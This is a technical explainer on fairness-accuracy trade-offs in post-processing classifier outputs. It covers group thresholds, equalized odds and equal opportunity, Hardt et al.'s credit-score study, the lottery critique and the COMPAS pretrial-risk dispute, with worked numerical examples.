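# Fairness-accuracy trade-offs when a trained classifier's outputs are adjusted: thresholds, label transport and linear relaxation

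## Scores, thresholds and measures of parity

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Most classifiers are statistical models fitted to past cases with known outcomes. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use them to make decisions about people. Even when nobody designed a model to treat groups differently, it often accepts, flags or misjudges members of one race, sex or age group at a higher rate than members of another. Post-processing is one family of remedies, which adjusts the model's outputs and leaves the trained model unchanged. It can bring the groups' rates closer together, usually with some loss of accuracy, and the fairness-accuracy trade-off describes how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in the gap.

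### From a score to a decision

A model of this kind usually gives each person a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of the positive outcome. People who score above a threshold get the positive decision, and everyone else gets the negative one.

Which outcome counts as positive is a convention. In lending, it may be repayment, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. In a tool that looks for high-risk people, the positive outcome is the bad one, so a false positive is a person wrongly flagged as high-risk. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that this reversal often causes confusion.

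The usual threshold is 1/2, because above it the positive outcome is more likely than not. This threshold gives the fewest errors, but it is best only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Suppose a wrong acceptance is three times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Accepting someone with score s then has an expected harm of 3(1 − s) and refusing them has an expected harm of s, so accepting is better only when s is above 0.75. This calculation assumes that scores match real frequencies. The ideal is the Bayes-optimal score, the true probability of the outcome given everything the model may use, and real models only approximate it.

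Once the outcomes are known, each decision is a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), false negative (FN) or true negative (TN). The confusion matrix lists the number of each, and the common measures are ratios of these counts.

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A useless rule can still have high accuracy. For example, a model that predicts "no fatal accident" for every driver will be right almost every time.

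### Two groups under one threshold

A small invented population makes the rates concrete. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and the scores take only four values.

| Score | People in A | Positive outcomes in A | People in B | Positive outcomes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

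The base rate, the share of people with a positive outcome, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The scores are accurate as probabilities in both groups. For example, among people who score 0.6, 18 of 30 in A and 12 of 20 in B have the positive outcome.

A threshold of 0.5 applied to everyone accepts 30 + 40 = 70 people in A, of whom 18 + 32 = 50 have the positive outcome and 20 do not. Of the 30 it refuses, 10 have the positive outcome and 20 do not. In B it accepts 20 + 10 = 30 people, of whom 20 have the positive outcome and 10 do not, and refuses 70, of whom 20 have the positive outcome and 50 do not.

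| Rate | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 70/100 = 0.70 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 50/60 = 0.83 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 0.33 |
| False positive rate | 20/40 = 0.50 | 10/60 = 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 50/70 = 0.71 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 70/100 = 0.70 | 70/100 = 0.70 | 0 |

Accuracy is the same in both groups, with 30 mistakes in each, but 20 of the mistakes in A are acceptances of people who should have been refused, while 20 of those in B are refusals of people who should have been accepted. If this were lending, a borrower who would repay would have a five-in-six chance of getting the loan in A and a one-in-two chance in B. Precision barely differs, so a lender that checked only how its approved loans perform would notice almost no difference between the groups.

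These gaps come from the difference between the two groups' score distributions, not from any use of the group label. B's members are concentrated at the lower scores, so a single cut-off falls at a different point in each distribution.

### Three parity criteria, and calibration

Write Y for the outcome, D for the decision (1 if positive), S for the score and G for the group.

Demographic parity asks for equal shares of positive decisions:

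P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The main complaint against demographic parity is that its formula does not include the outcome Y. *Classification* gives the example of a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The hiring satisfies demographic parity, but the group hired carelessly then builds up a poor track record.

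Equal opportunity looks only at people whose outcome is in fact positive, and asks for equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The two error-rate criteria are useful for showing which groups bear the model's mistakes. But when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality makes decisions worse for some group than they need to be. Both criteria also rely on Y being a fair record of what each person deserved.

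Exact parity may reduce accuracy too much, so in practice people measure the parity gap, which is how far a rule falls short of parity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, measure it as the difference between the groups in the rate the criterion equalizes. Equalized odds equalizes two rates, so they take the larger of the two differences. In the example, the gap is 0.40 for demographic parity and 0.33 for both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

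Calibration concerns the score, before any threshold. Among people with score s, a share s should have the positive outcome, in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every s

Using one threshold for everyone requires calibration within groups, because a score of 0.7 must mean a 70% chance for members of every group, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Ordinary training often produces this property. *Classification* reports that a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained on census income data from California, Texas and Florida gave scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes without any intervention. Calibration within groups generally fails if the model cannot detect group membership from the data, either directly or through other features.

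Calibration is also a weak property. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are positive, scores of 0.6 for everyone in A and 0.4 for everyone in B are perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of A and none of B. Separate thresholds for each group, with a lottery where needed, can make decisions based on calibrated scores satisfy any one of the three parity criteria. When base rates differ, however, no thresholds can achieve both equalized odds and equal precision unless the rule produces no false positives or no true positives.

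### Where post-processing acts

Developers can narrow the gaps between groups before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data, by reweighting or resampling cases or by transforming features so that they carry less information about the group. In-processing changes the training, for example by adding a penalty on disparity or an adversary, a second model trained to predict the group from the first model's outputs. Post-processing computes new decisions from the trained model's scores and, usually, the group.

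Most research has gone into training. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review that counted 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and only 56 on post-processing. One good reason for this is that an optimizer that includes the parity criterion from the start can in principle reach the best result, whereas post-processing cannot add information that the scores lack.

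The reasons for choosing post-processing are mostly practical. An organisation that buys a model often gets only its scores, which leaves post-processing as the only option. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) adds cases where retraining is possible in principle but governance, cost or latency make it impractical. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates a standard threshold-setting tool because it works on any classifier already in production.

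Post-processing also takes little computation. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, timed several methods on large census datasets and found that one popular in-processing method took about ten times as long to fit as the plain model underneath it. A single post-processing program works with any model that produces scores. It also lets an organisation change how much disparity it tolerates without retraining. Cruz and Hardt used one trained model to compute a separate decision rule for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.

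*CAFP* (2026) compares eight fairness methods by what they require. The three established post-processing methods among them work without retraining or access to the model's internals, but they require each person's group label at the moment of decision. Many organisations do not have that information, and some may not lawfully use it.

### The frontier

The fairness-accuracy frontier is a curve showing the highest accuracy that any rule can reach at each permitted parity gap, with the gap on the horizontal axis. If a rule lies below the curve, it is possible to improve its fairness or its accuracy without worsening the other, but a rule on the curve cannot become fairer, by the chosen measure, without becoming less accurate.

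In the example, the curve for demographic parity reaches its highest accuracy, 70%, at a gap of 0.40. The best decision about a person with score s is wrong with probability s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller. In each group these probabilities add up to 30 errors per hundred people, so no rule that uses only these scores can be more than 70% accurate.

Accepting ten of the thirty people in B who have a score of 0.4 moves the rule left along the curve. On average, four of the ten will have the positive outcome, so accepting them all produces four correct decisions, while refusing them all would have produced six. This expected loss of two correct decisions out of 200 lowers accuracy to 69%. Acceptance in B rises to 40%, and the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30.

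Reversing a decision near the threshold loses less accuracy than reversing one far from it. At a score of 0.4 or 0.6, a reversal loses 0.2 of a correct decision on average; at 0.2 or 0.8, it loses 0.6. A sensible rule makes the reversals that lose the least accuracy first, so the frontier is typically flat near the unconstrained end and steeper towards parity. Zeng and colleagues proved that each further equal cut in the gap loses at least as much accuracy as the one before, for a class of gap measures that includes those for demographic parity and equal opportunity.

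They also derived the rule that attains the frontier, and for these measures it is a separate threshold for each group. For demographic parity, with A the group that has the higher acceptance rate, the thresholds are

t(A) = 1/2 + λ / (2π(A)) and t(B) = 1/2 − λ / (2π(B))

where π is the group's share of the population and λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 0 both thresholds are 1/2. In the example each group is half the population, so λ = 0.1 puts the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.4, exactly where the scores clump. That is why the move above took only ten of thirty people with the same score, and why some lottery must pick them. With finely graded scores the ties, and the lottery, disappear.

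Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use such formulas to estimate the frontier from only scores and group labels. They vary λ, estimate the error and the gap at each value, and join the points. They tested this on synthetic data with exactly known probabilities, on images with scores averaged from human labels, and on the Adult census dataset with scores from a logistic regression. At a given gap, their curve showed lower error than every competing method except one, which optimises a different lower bound and is not guaranteed to find the true frontier. The Adult curve is less reliable than the synthetic one because the statistical guarantees assume exact probabilities, and the logistic regression only estimates them.

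A frontier also depends on the information available. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) points to projects that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. This is consistent with the trade-off curve, because better data produce better scores, which have their own frontier.

### Which accuracy, and compared with what

Saying that parity lowered accuracy by one point is incomplete, because accuracy is agreement with recorded labels. If those labels are biased against a group, a model gains accuracy by reproducing the bias. Wick, Panda and Tristan raised this problem in *Unlocking Fairness*, and it leads Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) to argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that the trade-off can vanish on unbiased data.

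The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a lender has been running the example population at a common threshold of 0.7. It accepts 40 people in A and 10 in B, a gap of 0.30, and gets 64 decisions right in A and 66 in B, an accuracy of 65%. Now it switches to the rule that uses 0.5 for everyone and adds ten people from B. The gap stays at 0.30 and accuracy rises to 69%. Against the lender's old practice, the adjustment gained four points. Against a common threshold of 0.5, it lost one. Both figures are correct, and a report that gives only one of them can make the same rule look free or costly. (If the lender chose 0.7 because bad loans are expensive, accuracy was the wrong yardstick to begin with.)

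The way some methods work makes this confusion more likely. The method that *Fairness Theatre* (2026) calls GetFair, one of six it tests on a purchased model, tunes a single threshold for everyone to optimize a weighted mix of fairness and accuracy. Part of any gain may come from replacing a poor starting threshold.

Cruz and Hardt found two recurrent errors in comparisons of fairness methods. Researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, so they mistook the benefit of a better model for the benefit of a better fairness method. They also required exact parity of post-processing while allowing other methods some disparity between groups. A sound comparison uses the same scores and allows the same disparity for every method.

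## Credit scores: a separate threshold for each group

The modern practice of setting a separate threshold for each group goes back to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which studied American credit scores. The paper proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as criteria, and showed how to satisfy either one using a model that someone else has already trained. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), later researchers adopted the method as a standard tool for equalizing error rates. The open-source library Fairlearn offers a version of it.

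Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfect model could meet. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another will repay. A lender that correctly predicted who would repay and lent only to those people would violate demographic parity, because it would approve the two groups at different rates. It would still satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups.

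### Derived predictors

The method produces a rule that Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor. Its decision depends only on a person's score and group, and possibly on a random draw. If the model outputs only yes or no, that output replaces the score. Two people in the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of a positive decision.

Choosing the rule requires knowing the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes in the population. Aggregate counts are enough, so nobody has to share individual records. For a yes-or-no model with two groups, only eight counts are needed. Because the rule explicitly uses group membership, it can be unlawful in some settings, such as employment in the United States.

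### ROC curves and their overlap

Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. The group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Scores in the example population take only four values, so each group's curve has few points.

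| Scores accepted | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and above | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and above | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lottery makes the points in between attainable. Suppose a lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant in B, to decide whether to accept from 0.6 upwards or from 0.4 upwards. The group's rates then fall halfway between those of the two thresholds, at 0.32 and 0.65. Other odds give other points on the straight line between them. All such mixtures together fill the convex hull of the curve, which is the smallest region without dents that contains it. (Its lower edge is the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance.)

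Equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point on this diagram, so that point must lie where the groups' hulls overlap. The best choice is on the upper-left edge of the overlap. At each false positive rate, this edge follows the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group for which the score predicts worst limits the true positive rate for all groups.

This is also why equalized odds usually requires some random decisions. A fixed threshold puts each group at a point on its own curve, and two curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. If they cross elsewhere, the crossing may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. To equalize the odds at any other point, the lender has to put at least one group below its curve, which only a mixture of two thresholds can do. The lender then refuses people below both thresholds, accepts people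 above both, and gives those in between a fixed chance of acceptance.

Equal opportunity only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the height of a point on the ROC curve. A continuous ROC curve passes through every height, so one fixed threshold per group is enough.

### The linear program for a yes-or-no model

If the model gives only a yes or a no, a derived predictor has just two settings per group: the probability p₁ of accepting someone the model accepted, and the probability p₀ of accepting someone it refused. The new rates in each group are

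new true positive rate = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

new false positive rate = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the model's original rates in that group. These are fixed numbers, so the new rates are linear in the settings, and so is the expected harm from errors. Hardt and colleagues therefore find the best rule with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. It has four variables, each between 0 and 1, and two equations that make the groups' rates equal. Equal opportunity drops the equation for false positives, and replacing the equations with inequalities would allow a stated gap.

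Suppose a lender in the example knows only the decisions made at a threshold of 0.5. For A, the program gives p₁ = 0.75 and p₀ = 0, so the lender refuses a random quarter of the people it would have accepted. For B, it gives p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0.25, so the lender accepts a random quarter of the people it would have refused. Both groups end up with a true positive rate of 0.625 and a false positive rate of 0.375. Accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%.

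Much of this loss is avoidable. The lottery in A is as likely to exclude someone who scored 0.8 as someone who scored 0.6, because the lender cannot tell them apart.

### Using the score

With the full score, a lender can reverse the decisions closest to the threshold first. The hulls may now have curved edges, which a linear program cannot describe exactly, so Hardt and colleagues use ternary search. For equal opportunity, they search over the true positive rate that the groups share. The expected loss of the best rule is a convex function of that rate, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Each round compares the loss at one third and two thirds of the range, then discards the outer third next to the point with the higher loss. About 17 rounds narrow the range to a thousandth of its original width.

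In the example, to give both groups a true positive rate of 0.8, the lender needs 32 true positives out of 40 in B, and gets them by accepting everyone who scores 0.4 or more. In A it needs 48 out of 60. Accepting everyone at 0.8 provides 32, and accepting a random eight ninths of the people at 0.6 provides the other 16 on average. The random selection is necessary only because so many people share a score. On average the lender then makes 69.3 correct decisions in A and 64 in B, so accuracy falls from 70% to 66.7%.

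When both groups have the same true positive rate, accuracy is equally high at every rate from 0.53 to 0.8 and no higher at any other rate. At 0.53, the lender accepts 40% of A and about 33% of B. At 0.8, it accepts about 67% of A and 60% of B. The lender therefore cannot use accuracy to choose between giving loans to more people in B and giving loans to fewer people in A.

Demographic parity would do slightly worse here, requiring 40 reversed decisions and leaving accuracy at 66%. The equal opportunity rule at 0.8 also satisfies equalized odds, since the false positive rate is 0.47 in both groups. This coincidence arises because the symmetrical numbers make the two ROC curves share a straight segment.

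Precision in B, however, falls from 67% to 53%, while in A it stays at about 72%. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* treats this conflict between equal error rates and equal precision as the problem that remains after post-processing, and proposes resolving it by changing the stakes of the decision.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on a sample of 301,536 people from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). They call the scores FICO scores, after the best-known American brand, but they are TransRisk scores from TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency. The four groups are Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

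The data have some weaknesses. About 20% of the sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Race came from Social Security records, and until 1981 the application form offered only "white", "black" and "other". For people who had applied only before then, the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which of the newer categories they would have chosen, so the Hispanic and Asian groups are partly based on predictions. The sample consists of people with credit records, who were not necessarily applying for a loan.

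The simulated lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. Lending to someone who defaults therefore costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. The 18% is the chance of defaulting on any account. The chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was only about 2%, but Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

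They compared five rules, each of which earns as much as its constraint allows.

| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit | Access to loans among non-defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default | 100% | Black non-defaulters qualify much less often than others |
| Race-blind | One for everyone, at the score where 82% overall do not default | 99.3% | Black non-defaulters again qualify much less often |
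| Equal opportunity | One per group | 92.8% | Equal in all groups |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a lottery in between | 80.2% | Equal in all groups, but slightly lower than under equal opportunity |
| Demographic parity | One per group | 69.8% | The pattern reverses, and black non-defaulters qualify more often |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 19.8% and demographic parity 30.2%. The score predicted default most accurately for white people. The lender can still use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity, but equalized odds requires the lender to classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

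These losses are in profit under one set of prices, so they are not comparable with the accuracy figures in the example. The ranking can also differ in other settings. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a lender that gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. The two groups in this simulation are equally likely to repay but have different score distributions, and equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity.

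Hardt and colleagues also defend their criteria by the incentives they create. A lender that only maximizes profit may decide that learning to predict a small group well isn't worth the expense, and it then refuses loans to good borrowers in that group. Under equal opportunity the lender bears the loss instead. It must approve the same share of good borrowers in that group as in the others, and because it can't identify them well, it also approves more people who default. The lender can reduce these losses by collecting better data, which the borrowers cannot do. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because it counts only the lender's losses on bad loans, and a default also harms the borrower.

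### How close to the best possible rule

Hardt and colleagues proved that retraining has no advantage over post-processing when the score is Bayes-optimal. For any fairness criterion that depends only on outcomes, groups and decisions, some rule derived from the score and the group does as well as any rule that uses all the features.

The proof starts with the best rule that satisfies the criterion and may use every feature. A new rule replaces each person with a random stand-in who has the same score and group, then applies the original rule to the stand-in's features. A Bayes-optimal score already contains all the information the features carry about the outcome, so the swap changes neither the error rates nor the expected harm. The new rule uses only the score, the group and a random draw, so it is a derived predictor.

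Real scores are only approximations, and the second theorem limits how much this matters:

loss of the derived rule ≤ loss of the best equalized-odds rule + 2√2 × d

Here d is the distance between the actual score and the Bayes-optimal one. Within each of the four combinations of group and outcome, the share of people above a threshold can differ between the two scores, and d is the largest such difference over all thresholds and combinations. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and d is 0.02, the adjusted rule makes at most 5.7 more mistakes per hundred people than the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

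This result is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee for a particular model, because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal score on real data, so nobody can measure d directly. It also compares the adjusted model only with other rules that satisfy the criterion, so the loss relative to the unadjusted model can still be large. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) confirms that post-processing can always attain equalized odds, but a rule that refuses everyone also attains it. Hardt and colleagues recommend trying better features and more data first, and post-processing only when these are no longer an option.

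Both theorems assume that the lender knows the population's rates exactly. In practice the lender estimates them from a sample, and *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* finds that the estimated thresholds can be very sensitive to noise when the sample is small. Its method keeps the geometry of the 2016 paper. It estimates each group's hull, chooses the best permitted point in each, and looks for the mixture of thresholds that reaches those points while changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

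### Two situations that look the same

Even with perfect data, equal error rates cannot show whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two invented situations.

In the first scenario, the model has two features. One, such as the language spoken at home, reveals a person's group but doesn't otherwise help predict the outcome. The other, such as a driving record, is related to the group only through the outcome. The most accurate score combines the driving record with a bonus or penalty for the person's group, which looks like profiling. Using the driving record alone satisfies equalized odds.

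In the second case, a single feature such as wealth determines the chance of repaying a loan, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which doesn't depend on group membership. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to subtract a correction for group membership, so two people from different groups with the same wealth, and therefore the same chance of repaying, get different scores.

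Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, groups, accurate scores and corrected scores have the same joint distribution in both situations. In each, 88% of one group and 12% of the other have the positive outcome. An auditor who sees only this information must reach the same verdict on both. Seeing the features as well would not let the auditor tell the situations apart, unless the auditor also knew what the features meant or how they came to be related to the outcome.

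The same adjustment thus removes profiling in one case and introduces a group preference in the other. Hardt and colleagues therefore present a violation of their criteria as grounds for investigation rather than proof of discrimination, and they do not regard compliance as proof of fairness.

### Coin-flips and sharp cut-offs

Another objection concerns people whose scores fall near or between the thresholds. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) pointed out that when the method adjusts yes-or-no predictions, a random draw decides whose prediction changes. Small, Sokol and colleagues developed the objection in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2024), using the same credit data, with scores rescaled from 0 to 100 and accuracy as the goal.

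The equalized-odds rule refuses white applicants who score below 25, accepts those who score 50 or more, and gives the rest a 50% chance of a loan. An applicant who scores 24.5 is refused, while one who scores 25 has a 50% chance, although the first is only 1.03 times as likely to default. The applicant who scores 25 also has the same chance as one who scores 49.5, despite being 6.6 times more likely to default. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

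Black applicants who score between 23.5 and 85 have a 97.2% chance of acceptance under the same rule. No white applicant has that chance at any score, and no black applicant has a 50% chance. Small and colleagues consider this a separate kind of unfairness and propose a criterion against it, equalized individual odds. It requires that if applicants with some score in one group have a given chance of acceptance, applicants with some score in every other group have the same chance.

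Their remedy is to replace the flat stretch between the thresholds with a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The simplest version consists of two straight lines. If t₀ and t₁ are the thresholds and p is the average chance between them, the lines meet at height p, at the score

τ = t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀)

This keeps the average chance equal to p when every score between the thresholds counts equally. Small and colleagues then search for new values of t₀, t₁ and p that satisfy equalized odds. For white applicants they find t₀ = 9.5, t₁ = 52 and p = 0.348, which put the joint at about 37 and give the following chances.

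| White applicant's score | Chance with two thresholds | Chance with two straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0% | 19% |
| 25 | 50% | 19% |
| 49.5 | 50% | 89% |

The change had almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy for white applicants was 82.42% with the two thresholds and 82.44% with the straight lines, and three other curves performed about equally well. The equalized-odds gap was 0.28 when each group's threshold was chosen purely for accuracy, and less than 0.0002 with every version of the adjustment.

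A rising curve of this kind is equivalent to drawing each applicant's threshold at random from a range of values, whereas the 2016 method draws it from only two. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) reaches a similar solution for people who can raise their scores with effort. With a fixed threshold, someone just close enough makes the effort and gets accepted, while an almost identical person slightly further away decides it isn't worthwhile. Zuo and Khalili prove that a random threshold avoids this jump, as long as no narrow range of thresholds is too probable. A linear program finds the most accurate distribution that meets this condition and can include demographic parity as a further constraint.

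The smooth curves solve less of the problem than Small and colleagues suggest. Hispanic applicants, whose ROC curve is the lowest at the chosen point, keep a single threshold of 30 under every version. Their chance still jumps from zero to certainty, without the intermediate chances open to the other groups, so the four groups together do not satisfy equalized individual odds. Some curves are also steep. With the two straight lines, one extra point of score can raise a black applicant's chance by 22 percentage points. The lottery also decides more cases in some groups than it did before. For white applicants, the range of scores subject to it grows from 25 points to 42.5.

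## Pretrial risk scores in Broward County: what parity costs

American courts use risk scores to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In this setting, the positive outcome is a new offence and the positive decision is a high-risk label or detention. The best-known dispute about such scores began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida.

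### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept those scored before trial, and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. They had enough follow-up data for 7,214 people. They counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending.

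| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates, because among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe defended the score on its precision, since a high-risk label was right about equally often in both groups. ProPublica answered that precision reflects how the score looks to the judges who use it, and that the score looks very different to the defendants it misclassifies.

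The scores were also calibrated, at least in the sense that a given score meant the same risk in both groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants were arrested again.

### Why both sides could not be satisfied

Equal precision and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ, as mentioned in the opening section. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let a group of N people have base rate b, and let v be the tool's precision in that group. The tool correctly flags b × TPR × N people, and for every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − b)N people who did not reoffend gives

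FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates, b, are also equal. The exceptions are tools whose flags are all correct or all wrong.

In ProPublica's data, b/(1 − b) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A tool with the same precision and true positive rate in both groups would therefore have had a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. Base rates account for much of the disparity, but COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, and produced more false positives in doing so.

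Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. Let x be a group's average score among people with the negative outcome and y the average among people with the positive outcome. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the base rate:

b = (1 − b)x + by, and therefore x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same as well, unless the score is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). In the example population from the opening section, x is 0.50 in group A and 0.33 in group B, while y is 0.67 in A and 0.50 in B.

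### The price of parity

These theorems rule out some combinations of criteria, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost by meeting a single one. For demographic parity, that loss follows from penalizing the gap. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derived the most accurate rule this way. The rule's thresholds are the ones given in the opening section, with the penalty weight written as L instead of λ.

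Suppose group A, with share p of a population of N people, has the higher rate of positive decisions, and group B has share q. The aim is to minimize the error rate plus L times the gap. Accepting someone in A who has score s causes 1 − s expected mistakes, and refusing them causes s. Accepting them also widens the gap by 1/(pN). After multiplying everything by N, accepting is better when

1 − s + L/p < s, which means s > 1/2 + L/(2p)

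In B, accepting someone narrows the gap by 1/(qN), so accepting is better when

1 − s − L/q < s, which means s > 1/2 − L/(2q)

L is the accuracy lost for each unit of gap closed. In the example population, each reversal at a score of 0.6 in A or 0.4 in B lowers accuracy by 0.001 and closes 0.01 of the gap, so L is 0.1. Parity requires 40 reversals and 60 people have these scores, so L stays at 0.1 until the gap is closed. Closing the 40-point gap therefore lowers accuracy by 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

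The formula also shows that a small group's threshold moves further. If A is 90% of the population, B is 10% and L is 0.05, A's threshold rises only to 0.53 while B's falls to 0.25. One extra acceptance changes a small group's acceptance rate much more than a large group's, so most of the corrections that lose little accuracy are in the small group.

Menon and Williamson found that the total loss of accuracy from parity depends on how closely the outcome and the group are aligned. The loss is small if the features that predict reoffending are poor predictors of race, but if they also predict race, almost every correction has to override a useful prediction. The same derivation applies when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, except that the shifts start from a threshold other than 1/2.

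An organisation is more likely to know what gap it can tolerate than how much accuracy it would give up to narrow it. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, gave an algorithm, FairBayes, that computes L from the permitted gap. If the unadjusted gap is already small enough, L is zero. Otherwise the algorithm finds L by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. This works because raising L never increases the signed gap between A and B. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derived the same threshold shift as the two-class case of a more general result.

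### What parity would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the harm from requiring parity, measured in crimes and detentions. They used ProPublica's records for 3,377 black and white defendants and predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own model on the available features other than race instead of using the COMPAS score. Their model ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, and adding race did not improve it.

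The objective is the number of violent crimes that detention prevents minus a fixed cost for each person detained. Without a parity requirement, the best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds that cost, whatever their race. A parity requirement changes the best rule to one with a separate threshold for each group. If detention rates must be equal, this is because the court should detain the riskiest people in each group until it reaches the common rate. If false positive rates must be equal, the proof starts from any rule that detains some lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people of the same race. Swapping them in proportions that keep the false positive rate unchanged prevents more crime.

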